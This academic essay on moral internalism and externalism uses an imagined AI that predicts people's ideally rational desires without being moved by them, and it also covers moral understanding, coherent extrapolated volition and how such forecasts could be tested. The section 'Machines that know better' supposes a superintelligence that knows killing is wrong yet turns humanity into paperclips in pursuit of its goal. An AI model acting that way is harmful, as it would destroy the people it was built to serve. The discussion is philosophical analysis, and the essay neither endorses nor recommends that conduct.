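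Lyons finds two weaknesses in this reply. First, someone can be less coherent than she might be without being incoherent. You might believe that a fully rational you would want to go to bed earlier, yet not want to do so yourself. You could be more rational, but it seems harsh to call you irrational. Second, the comparison between desires and beliefs may fail, because some desires appear unexpectedly and persist however much we deliberate. The first point is more damaging, because if Ben is only less than perfectly rational, externalists can agree with Smith about him, since few of us are perfectly rational about anything.

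Strandberg argues that Smith uses two standards of rationality. Smith's definition of full rationality requires a person's desires to be well informed and to cohere with one another. His argument about the two colleagues requires a person's desires to fit her *beliefs* about what she would desire if she were fully rational. These standards can conflict. Suppose Ben wrongly believes that a fully rational Ben would want him to keep quiet, and so comes to want this. His new desire fits his belief, but a fully rational Ben would not have it. Someone could also meet the second standard while being ignorant, unimaginative or torn between other desires.

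Geoffrey Sayre-McCord had already asked whether a belief and a desire can cohere at all. Smith himself holds that the two differ in function, since a belief tends to disappear when we see that the world doesn't match it, while a desire tends to persist and dispose us to change the world. Strandberg thinks Smith's answer to Sayre-McCord was mostly about coherence among desires, which leaves open whether a belief and a desire can cohere.

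Smith can deal with some of this. In *The Refined Moral Problem*, he describes the link between these beliefs and desires as a "wide-scope" requirement, meaning that it applies to the combination. Under this requirement, Ben must not both believe that his fully rational self would want him to keep quiet and lack the desire to keep quiet. He can comply by acquiring the desire or by giving up the belief, and if the belief is false, giving it up satisfies both of Smith's standards. But this doesn't answer Sayre-McCord, because it doesn't explain why the belief and the desire must match.

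Eric Wiland describes a case in which a mismatch between judgement and motivation seems harmless. A couple who want to revive their sex life consult an expert therapist, who forbids them to have sex for a week because she expects the ban to make it exciting again. As she planned, they lose the desire to hold back while believing that they ought to. Lyons answers on Smith's behalf that reasons depend on what an ideal advisor would want, not on what she would say. The couple also presumably have some desire to follow the therapist's instructions, since they went to her for help, and the practicality requirement can be met by having only some motivation. But Lyons accepts that such cases are awkward for Smith. If the couple had wholly lost the desire to hold back, they would be open to criticism under the requirement for responding exactly as a good advisor intended.

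Lyons suggests that Smith should talk about motivation instead of desire. It seems more plainly incoherent to believe that reason would move you to act and yet not be moved. However, the change helps only if people can be motivated without a relevant desire, which Smith denies. He would be saving the practicality requirement by giving up one of the three claims he set out to reconcile.

The requirement also makes Strandberg's worry about objectivity more pressing. Smith says that Ana is irrational if she dismisses advice tailored to her. But tailored advice may vary with what she happens to want, and Smith regards reasons that vary with people's actual desires as arbitrary. Strandberg points out that Smith would then have to conclude that no act is right, rather than that different acts are right for different people.

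### When indifference breaks the requirement

Even if the practicality requirement is true, it applies only to judgements about one's own acts, and the unmoved predictor's belief is about Ana. Whether the predictor's indifference is irrational depends on what kind of thing it is and what it can do.

If the machine only calculates forecasts and has no aims, it isn't an agent, nothing is right or wrong for it to do, and the motivation requirement doesn't apply to it.

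Suppose instead that the system is an agent but has no means of reporting Ana's friend. It can judge that Ana ought to report without judging that it ought to do anything itself, so the requirement seems not to apply to it. But the system can infer from Smith's claim about objectivity that reporting would be right for it too if it were in Ana's position. People have desires about situations they will probably never face, such as a desire to stay calm if their house catches fire. If the system drew the inference but had no desire to report if it were in Ana's position, Smith could call it irrational.

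Even then, the system would not have to want *Ana* to report. A chess player can see which move her opponent ought to make, be ready to make it in his place, and hope that he misses it. The comparison is imperfect because her judgement is about winning, but it shows that being ready to do something yourself is different from wanting someone else to do it. So the system could have the readiness that Smith requires and still be an unmoved predictor.

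Suppose the system finds another dangerous mistake in the company's records and can send a warning. It judges that sending one is the right thing for it to do, but has no inclination to send it. Under the practicality requirement, the system is irrational, but only if it has really made that judgement. A woman with severe depression may know that she ought to ring her mother and have no motivation to do it, and the requirement allows that the system could likewise make a moral judgement without being motivated by it.

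On Smith's more recent theory, the system is at fault for a different reason. In his 2024 article, ideal agents want everyone to be helped and want not to interfere with others. A system that can reflect on its reasons but doesn't care whether customers are maimed is therefore a defective agent, whether or not it ever judges that anything is right for it to do. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), Smith condenses the moral part of this theory into "Help, but don't interfere" and adds a non-moral principle, "Do what you want", to be weighed against it. A reflective agent with no wants of its own would have no non-moral reasons to weigh against the moral ones. But the system's defect on this theory is that it lacks two desires, and it could lack them and still know exactly which desires it ought to have.

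### A fetish for doing right

Another of Smith's arguments for the practicality requirement starts from how good people change their minds. Suppose you have always voted for a libertarian party, and a friend convinces you that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If you are a good and strong-willed person, you will now want to vote for them. Smith asks what explains this change in your motivation.

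An internalist can explain why you now want to vote for the social democrats by saying that you are rational, and that rational people want to do what they judge right. Externalists can't appeal to the judgement alone, so they seem to need a desire you had all along. It can't be your desire to vote libertarian, because that would have kept you voting as before. It must be a general desire to do whatever is right, and you must now want to vote for the social democrats as a means of satisfying it.

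Smith thinks this misdescribes good people, who care directly about their families, about fairness and about other people's suffering. Imagine a man who saves his wife instead of a stranger, but only because he wants to do what is right and believes that saving her is right. Smith calls this a moral fetish. Philosophers call the man's general desire a desire to do what is right *de dicto*, and direct concern for the things that make acts right a desire to do what is right *de re*.

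Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, replies that a general desire to do what is right is often good to have. In one case, a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets a charming man at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because it would hurt her husband, but at the moment she doesn't care about his feelings. Her standing desire not to do wrong stops her. In another, a father discovers that his son is a murderer and knows that the son will be executed if he tells the police. He judges that he ought to tell them, and does. It would be strange to insist that a good father must have a direct desire to send his son to his death.

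Lillehammer also denies that externalists have to explain all good conduct by a general desire. They can accept that good people love their families directly, and that a new moral belief sometimes causes a new direct concern. For example, someone who has seen a war may come to care about human life for its own sake. Externalists add only that moral beliefs don't always have this effect, and that someone can lack the new concern without being irrational. They can explain why good and strong-willed people are so reliably moved by their moral judgements by saying that we wouldn't call them good and strong-willed otherwise.

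Lillehammer then turns the charge of fetishism against Smith. Suppose someone comes to believe that morality requires drowning disabled babies, and feels no inclination to do it. The practicality requirement implies that he is irrational, but a person who was moved by his moral judgements whatever their content would have a worse fetish than the man who saved his wife. Lillehammer proposes that a failure to be moved is irrational only when the person also has a good reason to do what he judges right. Smith can fairly answer that the man can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by giving up his appalling belief, but Lillehammer's proposal explains more simply why we are relieved that he feels no inclination to act on it.

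These replies seem enough to show that externalists can account for good people. They also suggest that if an engineer gave the unmoved predictor a standing desire to do whatever it judged right, it might behave like the woman at the party, doing the right thing without any direct concern for those affected. Whether we admired it or called it a fetishist, gaining this desire would not have given it any new knowledge of what is right.

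### "Right" in inverted commas

The views considered so far allow that someone can make a moral judgement without being moved by it. R. M. Hare denied this. He thought that someone who calls an act right but is wholly unmoved uses the word in inverted commas, to mean something like "what people call right". Similarly, an atheist may call a day holy and mean only that believers treat it as holy. Bromwich notes in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* that Smith takes a similar view of amoralists but makes an exception for people with depression. According to Smith, the best we can say of amoralists is that they "try to make moral judgements but fail."

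Hare's diagnosis doesn't fit the unmoved predictor very well, because the system isn't reporting what anyone calls right, and its forecasts might contradict what everyone now believes. If it uses "right" to mean "what fully rational people would want", that is very nearly what the word means on Smith's analysis, so Smith can't object that the system's judgement has the wrong content. He would have to say that a belief with the right content still isn't a moral judgement if the matching motivation is missing for the wrong sort of reason.

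The diagnosis is also hard to accept in the case of people who lose their moral motivation. Richard Joyce describes the Marquis de Sade's character Eugenie, who has a sensitive moral sense until a pair of libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but she is now repelled by the good and attracted to the wicked. It would be odd if she had stopped understanding the word "good" when her tastes changed. Most people seem to share this reaction. When the philosopher Shaun Nichols described to people a psychopath who says that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care, most thought that the psychopath really understood that it is wrong.

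Bromwich thinks such examples depend on the assumption that people understand a concept if they apply it to the right things, and that internalists should reject this assumption. She borrows a case from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he believes that they are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse if we sat on them. He dismisses the sofas he has seen people sitting on as exceptions. Albert applies the word correctly but doesn't understand what a sofa is. Amoralists might likewise sort right acts from wrong ones without understanding rightness.

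Albert's case is a useful warning that a long record of correct answers would not prove that the predictor understood the word "right". But we can say what Albert has got wrong about sofas. It is harder to say what the predictor has got wrong if it knows that right acts are those that fully rational people would want, and can explain why they would want them. An internalist will answer that it has missed the fact that right acts are to be done. The predictor might accept that claim too, and then the only thing left for it to lack is the motivation itself. Bromwich says that she uses the case only to undermine the externalist's assumption about understanding. The case does undermine that assumption, but it gives no independent reason to think that understanding rightness involves being motivated.

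Expressivists have such a reason. They hold that to judge an act wrong is to have an attitude towards it, such as disapproval, and that moral sentences express these attitudes. Early defenders such as A. J. Ayer concluded that moral judgements aren't beliefs because they motivate us and no belief does so by itself. Even an accurate forecast of Ana's ideal desires is a belief, so the system would need an attitude of its own to judge that Ana ought to report.

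This is the clearest argument that the system makes no moral judgement. But Smith observes that for traditional expressivists there are no moral beliefs, and therefore no moral knowledge. If they are right, neither the system nor Ana knows that Ana ought to report, however much Ana cares. Expressivists who want to say that Ana does know must explain what her knowledge is. If it consists in disapproving of silence after considering the facts properly, the system lacks it, even though it would know every fact that Ana considered and how a fully rational Ana would respond to them.

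Strandberg points out that we could make motivation necessary simply by reserving the name "moral judgement" for judgements that come with motivation, just as we call a man a husband only if he has a spouse. A man can become a husband without any change in his body or mind. On this version of internalism, the predictor could have exactly the same belief as Ana, and we would withhold the name from it because the predictor lacks motivation. That would settle how to describe the system, but not what it knows. Strandberg doubts that Smith could accept this version, because Smith says that moral judgements motivate us *if we are rational*, and this condition seems to depend on the content of the judgement.

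### What moral judgements are for

Some philosophers look for a position between Hare's and the externalists'. Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, grants that a person might know what is right and deliberately do something else, but thinks such cases are possible only where ethics normally moves people. One way to develop this idea is to say that moral judgements have the *function* of motivating us, even when they fail to do so.

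The account relies on Ruth Millikan's theory of biological functions. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why hearts exist today. A heart that cannot pump is still a heart, but a defective one. Moral judgements may have spread among our ancestors partly because they moved people to keep promises, help one another and refrain from theft, and groups whose members behaved this way did well. If so, an amoralist's judgement is like a heart that cannot pump. He does judge that he ought to help, but his judgement is defective, as well as his character.

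The functional account has a different implication for a society in which moral classifications have never motivated anyone. In an imagined distant country, a dictator severely punishes almost everything that we consider wrong, so people keep their promises out of fear. They pick up our radio broadcasts, and it becomes fashionable to use our moral words. They learn to classify acts as right and wrong as accurately as we do, but the classification has never influenced what any of them does. Many of us would hesitate to say that they make moral judgements. The functional account implies that they don't, because their classifications were never supposed to motivate anybody.

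The unmoved predictor looks more like a citizen of this country than like an amoralist. If its makers built it only to forecast, its forecasts do not have the function of moving it to act, so they are not even defective moral judgements. If its makers instead intended its forecasts to guide its actions, and a fault prevented this, it would make defective moral judgements, like the amoralist. So two systems could make all the same forecasts and inferences, but differ in whether they make moral judgements because their makers had different plans for them.

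That is an odd result if we are asking what the systems know, and a similar one arises for human beings. Suppose lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced a community exactly like ours. Its members would be moved by what they said about right and wrong, but on the strict version of the account they would make no moral judgements, because they would have no evolutionary history. A defender can accept this result, or can count any state that is similar enough to our moral judgements. The looser version gives a more plausible result about the swamp community, but it reopens the question about the predictor, because we then have to decide whether a state with the same content and grounds is similar enough.

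### Machines that know better

The same dispute has come up in arguments about whether a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would have to be good. Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything, including us, into paperclips. Olle Häggström considers how philosophy might rule this out. If there are objective moral truths that we can know, a superintelligence would presumably know them. If internalism is also true, it would be motivated to act on them.

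Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of internalism. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it does not imply that learning ethics will change what a machine wants. If a machine can write excellent papers on ethics, says that killing is wrong and then turns us all into paperclips, a strong internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung calls this "not comforting." The machine might also be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it, since it would make fewer paperclips with a different goal.

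Many internalists would not reach even Häggström's conclusion, because they think moral judgements motivate only agents who are rational or psychologically normal, and a superintelligence might be neither. Specialists in metaethics are also divided. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of them accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 45% towards externalism.

If Dung is right, someone worried about how a machine will behave doesn't need to settle the dispute between internalists and externalists. But the dispute matters a great deal to whether the machine knows what is right. If knowing something requires judging it to be so, a strong internalist who denies that the paperclip maker judges killing to be wrong must also deny that it knows killing is wrong.

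In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks asks what a machine would need to make its own moral judgements. Sparks thinks these judgements are like beliefs because we try to get them right, and like desires because they influence what we do. They also require what Sparks calls reflective distance. Whatever we are inclined to do, we can step back and ask whether it would be good, and our answer affects whether we do it. A system trained to predict people's moral judgements doesn't do this. Sparks adds that such a system would copy the opinions of imperfect people at one time and place.

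The worry about imperfect people doesn't apply to a system that predicts what *fully rational* people would want, but the point about distance does. Sparks requires the machine to be able to question its own aims, which is slightly different from Hare's demand for some motivation towards every act it judges right. Suppose a predictor's only aim is to answer questions accurately, and someone asks it for information that he plans to use to hurt Ana. Suppose also that it can forecast that a fully rational agent in its position would refuse. It begins to make a moral judgement in Sparks's sense only once that forecast can lead it to refuse, and by then it is at least partly motivated by the forecast.

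In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) separates abilities that Sparks combines. Responding to moral reasons involves noticing the morally important features of a situation, recognizing that they count for or against an act, and being able to change what one does because of them. Semler allows that an agent might recognize moral reasons without caring about them. The unmoved predictor fits this description. To forecast what Ana's ideal self would want, it may have to work out that the danger to customers counts in favour of reporting, but it could do this without being guided by that reason.

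Recognizing a moral reason takes more than producing the right answer. Semler imagines a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He avoids a wrong act, but not because it is wrong. Semler thinks that chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers are in a similar position, because they would give sexist answers if the raters had preferred them. Semler's evidence comes from models released up to 2024, so it doesn't show what current systems can do, but the distinction still applies to them. A predictor that had only learned which answers go with which cases would be like the man in Semler's example. A predictor that could explain why staying silent about a danger is wrong, and would change its forecast if nobody were in danger, would have a better claim to recognize the reason.

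Semler also argues that moral motivation doesn't require feelings. People often do the right thing out of habit or because they think it is right, without expecting to feel good afterwards, and some kind of goal might play the same role in a machine. If so, internalists can object that the unmoved predictor lacks a motive without concluding that no machine can make moral judgements.

Researchers who test language models now measure judgement and motivation separately. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) divides moral reasoning into judgement, motivation and implementation. A model shows judgement by evaluating cases, and motivation by sticking to its stated principles when users pressure it or ask it to play a role. This division suits externalists, since it allows a model to do well on judgement and badly on motivation. A strong internalist would say that a bad enough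 result on motivation casts doubt on whether the model was making moral judgements at all. Passing the motivation test also doesn't show that a model has motivation in the philosophers' sense, since it might keep to its principles only because a filter blocked every other answer.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) studies motivation more directly, by comparing what models report about their own motivation with their choices and performance. It also examines whether encouragement or discouragement changes the results. We could look for moral motivation in the same way, by checking whether a model that says it ought to warn someone is more likely to do so. This would help find out whether a system is unmoved. But Hare and an externalist could accept the same results and still disagree about whether an unmoved system had judged that it ought to give the warning.

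## Whether predicting ideal desires takes experience or brings understanding

Externalists think that the unmoved predictor can judge that Ana ought to report her friend's mistake, and strong internalists think it can't. A middle position is that the system might know that reporting is right and still lack something that matters, just as someone told by a good lawyer that a contract is void can know that it is without understanding why.

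### Knowing that an act is right and understanding why

Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, describes a man whose seriously ill friend asks him to help her kill herself. Unsure what to do, he asks his parish priest, whom he rightly respects, and accepts the answer. Hills allows that the man now knows what to do. But the priest has responded to the reasons for the answer and the man hasn't, because the priest didn't tell him what they were. Hills thinks that people who can make up their own minds properly about a moral question should do so, even if they could get the right answer by trusting someone else.

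In Hills's view, the person who asked the priest lacks moral understanding, which requires a grasp of why a moral claim is true. This grasp consists of six abilities. Suppose that Ana ought to report the mistake because it could injure customers. Someone who understands this can, at least to some extent:

1. follow another person's explanation of why Ana ought to report;
2. explain it in their own words;
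3. conclude from the danger to customers that Ana ought to report;
4. draw the right conclusion about similar cases, for example if the danger is to Ana's colleagues;
5. identify the danger as the reason, if told only that Ana ought to report;
6. identify the reasons in similar cases.

Hills thinks that someone can know why an act is right without having these abilities, and can also understand why without knowing. Suppose you read in a very inaccurate textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths. This is one of the few true statements in the book, and you conclude from it that he was evil. Hills says that you can't know this, because your source is unreliable, but you can understand why he was evil.

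None of the six abilities involves wanting anything, so a system could have all six without being moved. But accurate forecasts don't guarantee these abilities, because a system that just looks up Ana's ideal desires in a long list can't explain any of those desires. It might explain them very well if it instead forecast them by working through the considerations that would move her.

An intermediate case is a system that runs a detailed model of Ana without knowing how the model reaches its results. If someone asks about a danger to colleagues, the system can run the model again and give the right answer, but it hasn't inferred the answer from the danger. It could learn the reasons by experiment. If removing the danger from the case changes the forecast, but changing the company's name doesn't, the system has evidence about which of these matters. After enough experiments, it could answer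 questions about similar cases without running the model, and would have gained some understanding without starting to care.

Smith's analysis raises the question of what counts as explaining why an act is right. If ideal desires constitute rightness, reporting is right because a fully rational Ana would want it, and the system can give that explanation from the beginning. But this explanation wouldn't help anyone decide what to do about a danger to colleagues. The abilities Hills describes require knowing why the ideal Ana would want Ana to report. If ideal desires only track rightness, the system's forecast is more like the priest's answer, which is evidence that an act is right but doesn't explain why.

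Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, notes that most recent work treats moral understanding as understanding why something is so. That allows for someone who can explain why an act is wrong but doesn't grasp how its wrongness bears on what to do. The unmoved predictor need not have this problem either. It could know that the danger to customers settles what Ana should do, and would settle what the predictor itself should do in her place, without being inclined to act on that knowledge.

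### Is understanding what the system lacks?

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) argues that moral understanding consists of moral knowledge. In an example from Hills, Eleanor accepts a well-informed friend's claim that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. But Eleanor can't say whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals reared under better conditions. Hills thinks Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. Sliwa replies that there is a lot Eleanor doesn't know, such as how farms keep and slaughter animals. On Sliwa's view, understanding why something is wrong means knowing enough about why it is wrong. How much is enough depends on the context, just as what counts as an empty drawer does.

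If Sliwa is right, a system that knows enough about why Ana ought to report must also understand why. Most of what Eleanor is missing does seem to be knowledge. It is less clear that more facts would give her the ability to apply them, because someone can memorize many facts about farming and still be bad at working out what follows about fish. Sliwa could count these conclusions as further things to know, but then the knowledge that amounts to understanding would include most of what Hills wanted understanding to include.

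Sliwa also thinks that the abilities Hills requires for moral understanding are too intellectual. In Sliwa's example, Julie is honest and kind, and she does the right thing in any situation because she notices what matters. If someone asks her to justify what she does, she may shrug and say that it's just the right thing to do. She seems to have deep moral understanding but lacks several of the abilities on Hills's list. Sliwa therefore identifies the capacity for moral understanding with the ability to acquire moral knowledge from moral evidence. This knowledge must be available to guide the actions of whoever has it. The predictor might satisfy this condition, since knowledge can be available to guide action even if its possessor has no desire to act.

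*Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell 2012) describes someone much more like the predictor. Howell imagines an app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions reliably. One user, Urkel, knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he has to ask the app whether it is bad to cause pain unnecessarily. Once he has a few such answers, he can work out the rest and explain it as well as anyone. Howell thinks Urkel has moral understanding but is still seriously deficient.

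Howell contrasts Urkel with Alastair, who has strong intuitions and a sophisticated theory but has made a subtle mistake and reached a false conclusion. Alastair can't understand why his conclusion is true, since it is false, but he doesn't have Urkel's fault. Howell infers that the fault isn't a lack of understanding. He thinks relying on the app is a problem because the resulting beliefs are isolated from the person's character. A generous person's beliefs about giving go together with a readiness to give and pleasure in doing it, whereas a belief from Google Morals may have no connection with what the user feels or does.

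The predictor is like Urkel if it gets its basic moral judgements by forecasting what ideal selves would want. Howell's diagnosis explains why we would admire the predictor less than a kind person, but it doesn't show that the predictor knows less. The predictor has no generous or honest character from which its beliefs could be isolated. We may conclude that it isn't a good agent, as its indifference already suggested.

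Howell's argument is more troubling for Ana if she consults the system. He thinks there can be something wrong even with deferring to yourself. If you forgot all your moral views and learned that you used to think abortion wrong, it would seem odd to adopt that belief for this reason alone. He says the same about learning what you will judge in the future. Adopting a view because the system predicts she would hold it after ideal reflection is very similar to deferring to her future self.

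How bad this is depends on where the view comes from. Howell is less worried about someone who asks a priest to work out what her own values imply than about someone who asks the priest which values to have. Ana's case is like the first if her ideal self merely applies her present concern for customers more consistently, and like the second if vivid imagination has given her ideal self a concern that Ana doesn't share.

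### Does understanding involve feeling?

Hills treats moral understanding as a cognitive state, but some philosophers think it also includes emotion or motivation. Waggoner (2025), in *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, cites Laura Callahan's view that someone who understands why an act is wrong must "be moved to action or feel the import of explanations". If Callahan is right, a system with neither feelings nor motives can't understand why Ana's silence would be wrong. But her wording seems to allow that a system could understand this if it felt how terrible an injury would be, even if it had no desire that Ana report.

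*The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* similarly holds that appreciating a reason involves experiencing it as directing one to act. Its example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that he has decisive moral reason not to. We give Huck credit because he seems to respond to something that his explicit beliefs leave out. The unmoved predictor would be the reverse of Huck, since it could state the reasons for helping Jim but would not experience them as calling for anything.

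Waggoner points out that feeling the force of reasons can make it harder to do the right thing. Sue is deciding whether to invite her aging mother to live with the family. Inviting her is right, but it would strain Sue's marriage, put some stress on the children and bring meat into a vegan household. Sue understands all of this, while her husband Joe grasps only the main reason on each side. If understanding a reason involves feeling its pull, Sue may find it harder than Joe to send the invitation. A system that doesn't feel this pull could take every consideration into account without feeling torn.

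Hills agrees that moral feelings and moral understanding develop together, so the dispute is partly about where to draw the line between them. The six abilities are what a teacher or adviser needs. When we say that someone "doesn't really understand" what an injury would mean, we often want more from them than a good explanation. The predictor may lack understanding in that sense, but this doesn't count against its knowing that reporting is right, unless it needs the feeling to find out.

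### Could a system that has never grieved be accurate?

Idealization often includes experience. Lewis ties value to what we would want if we had the fullest imaginative acquaintance, and Rosati argues that a fully informed person may need new emotional capacities. If what Ana's ideal self would want depends on such experience, the system might also need that experience to predict it.

Sliwa uses George Orwell's account of a hanging in Burma to show how much difference an experience can make. As guards led the prisoner to the gallows, he stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell saw for the first time the "unspeakable wrongness" of killing a healthy man. Orwell already knew that hanging kills people, and he didn't reason his way to a new conclusion. In *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, Vanello (2025) argues that being wronged also gives people a distinctive understanding.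 They learn what it is like to make sense of their own life as that of someone who has been wronged in that way.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson helps distinguish understanding of this kind from accurate prediction. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns a new fact, gains an ability to imagine and recognize red, or comes to think about a familiar fact in a new way.

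Mary could already make excellent predictions in her room. She could say which paint a customer would call red and which of two curtains he would prefer. With complete knowledge of her own brain, she could even predict that seeing the tomato would delight her. Similarly, a system that has never grieved could know that a man who rarely visits his father will wish, after the funeral, that he had gone more often, though it might not know what that regret is like.

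However, Mary has complete physical knowledge by stipulation, whereas a real system would have to learn how experience changes desires. Suppose it had records of what 1,000 people wanted before and after a parent died. It could learn which people came to want more time with their families and which devoted themselves to work, and then forecast how the desires of people who had not yet lost a parent would change. It could learn about friendship in a similar way. A cook with no sense of taste can learn which dishes customers will like from what they leave on their plates.

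This method works best for experiences that many people have had. Nobody has had the full range of experiences that some theories require of an ideal self, so no records describe what such a person wants. The system would have to assume that the patterns it found in ordinary people also hold for an ideal self, or model the process that produces those patterns.

The philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that accurate moral judgement depends on being morally responsive. Denham, in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, defends an analogy between moral judgement and our perception of pictures and music. A man who hears no sadness in any melody will have trouble telling which ones are sad. He could learn from other listeners that slow tunes in a minor key are usually sad, but he might go badly wrong with an unfamiliar style of music. This suggests that responsiveness is very useful for people,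 who have little else to rely on in new cases, but it doesn't rule out other accurate methods.

### Does a simulated desire count as a desire?

A system could try to make up for its lack of experience by simulating someone who has it. It might build a detailed model of Ana, have the model imagine a customer's injury, and see what the simulated Ana wants. If the simulated Ana has a real desire for Ana to report, and that desire is part of the system, we may wonder whether the system is still unmoved.

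Simulating something doesn't always produce it. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a program that simulates someone doing long division does divide the numbers. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether desires are more like storms or more like long division in this respect. If a desire is any state that combines with beliefs to bring about what it is a desire for, then a detailed enough simulation might contain one. If desires also require a living body or conscious feeling, it might not.

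Even if the simulated Ana has a real desire, it needn't be the *system's* desire. A novelist can work out what a murderer wants by imagining it vividly, without wishing to kill anyone. The simulated desire guides the simulated Ana's choices but not what the system does with its own outputs, which might be only to print a forecast. The system would stop being unmoved if its makers connected its actions to her choices, so that it sent a warning whenever she decided to send one, but its forecast could stay exactly the same.

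A simulation with real desires and feelings would create a different problem, because it might be a person whose suffering mattered. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has warned against accidentally creating people by simulating them in full detail. He would like a model of idealized wishes that can evaluate conscious experiences without having any, but he compares this to modelling how things get wet without modelling water, and says he has no good idea how to build one.

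Yudkowsky also doubts that living a life always puts someone in a better position to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want a forecast of his idealized wishes to treat that craving as a reason to give him the drug. He would rather have the system model how his current values, including his concern for his future self, would judge the addict's life. The system would then have less need to reproduce the addict's experience. But it would give less weight to what he might learn from that experience, and the case of Orwell suggests that people can learn a great deal this way.

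### Acting on what people would want

Yudkowsky's interest in these questions comes from coherent extrapolated volition, a practical proposal he published in 2004. He proposed it as a goal for an AI far more capable than any human, if its builders are confident that they can give it a very complicated goal. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, the AI would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as the AI, and had perfect self-knowledge and more self-control.

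For example, if a friend asks you for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the fridge, you bring lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she knew what you know. The proposal extends this reasoning from missing facts to missing arguments and self-knowledge, and from one friend to all of humanity.

The word "coherent" matters because people's extrapolated wishes may differ. If nearly everyone would want not to be killed but people would disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect their lives and leave the toppings alone. Strength of preference can also count, so a minority who cared intensely about animals might outweigh a majority who were nearly indifferent. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) add in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that information may bring people's wishes closer together. Two people who want to worship different gods might agree more if they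 learned that neither god existed.

Yudkowsky also holds that "right" means what an idealized version of the speaker would want. Arbital covers this theory in a separate article, and one can accept the proposal without accepting the theory. Someone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's wishes might support the proposal because better-informed people would be more likely to discover those facts. Someone who doubts there are any moral facts might support it because it seems fair. One argument for the proposal is that people who disagree about what an AI should do can still agree on a procedure, as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to run an experiment.

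Someone could also accept the theory and reject the proposal, because acting on a bad forecast could be disastrous. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate the danger with a genie that enforces any moral principles you give it, exactly as you state them, throughout the universe and forever. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. They recommend theories of ideal preference as a promising alternative to listing principles, but name several unsolved problems, including which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to extrapolate, and whether a machine could run the process without doing unacceptable harm. Yudkowsky's original description includes what we would want if we "had grown up farther together", which they consider especially open to challenge.

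Yudkowsky's proposal differs from theories of rightness, particularly Smith's. It needs agreement only among people who exist now, and can tolerate some dissent, whereas Smith requires all possible rational beings to agree. A system could therefore do exactly what Yudkowsky proposed and still fall far short of Smith's definition of rightness.

Such a system would act on its forecasts, so it would not be unmoved. But its builders could make it by joining an unmoved predictor to a second system that carries out whatever the first predicts people would want. The proposal would depend heavily on the accuracy of the forecasts, but it wouldn't require either part to have moral knowledge or to understand why the wishes were good ones.

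### Checking a forecast that nobody can observe

As we saw, researchers can test forecasts of ideal desires only on people who have become slightly better informed or more reflective.

An invented example shows how much such a test can leave open. Researchers ask 100 people about dilemmas like Ana's, give them the relevant facts and a week to think, and ask again. Two computer models each correctly predict 95 of the 100 final answers. In both models, reflection makes people care more about strangers, but how long this continues differs. In the steady model, each week adds the same amount of concern until it levels off at 14. In the fading model, each week adds half as much as the week before.

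Suppose that Ana's loyalty to her friend has a fixed weight of 11, and her concern for customers starts at 6. The models predict that her concern will grow as follows:

| Weeks of reflection | Steady model | Fading model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Unlimited | 14 | 10 |

The models make the same predictions at one week, so they score the same on the test. But their predictions about the ideal Ana differ. In the steady model, her concern for customers eventually outweighs her loyalty, so she would want Ana to report. In the fading model it never does, so she would want Ana to stay silent. The score of 95 gives us no reason to prefer either forecast.

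The researchers could separate these two models by waiting three weeks, since only the steady model predicts that Ana will have changed her mind by then. But if the steady model passed, other models would match it for three weeks and differ later. Longer tests can eliminate some models, but people don't live long enough for any test to reach the limit.

Models can also differ in what they correct. People often make inconsistent choices, and Muehlhauser and Helm describe two ways of inferring their real preferences. One method treats the inconsistencies as random mistakes, while the other attributes them to a habit-driven system in the brain that sometimes overrides more deliberate choices. Suppose Ana usually says that people should report dangerous mistakes, but makes exceptions for friends. One model might treat her exceptions as part of a preference that she expresses imperfectly, while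 another might remove them as habit. Both models could predict her behaviour equally well but give her different ideal selves.

A model may also score highly by predicting what people already think. If 88 of the 100 people gave the same answer before and after the week, a program that repeated their first answers would score 88, even though it had learned nothing about the effects of reflection. A model that got all 88 of those right and scored 95 would have predicted only 7 of the 12 changes. To test whether a model can predict reflective judgement, researchers should therefore report its score on the people who changed their minds, and also how often it wrongly predicted a change.

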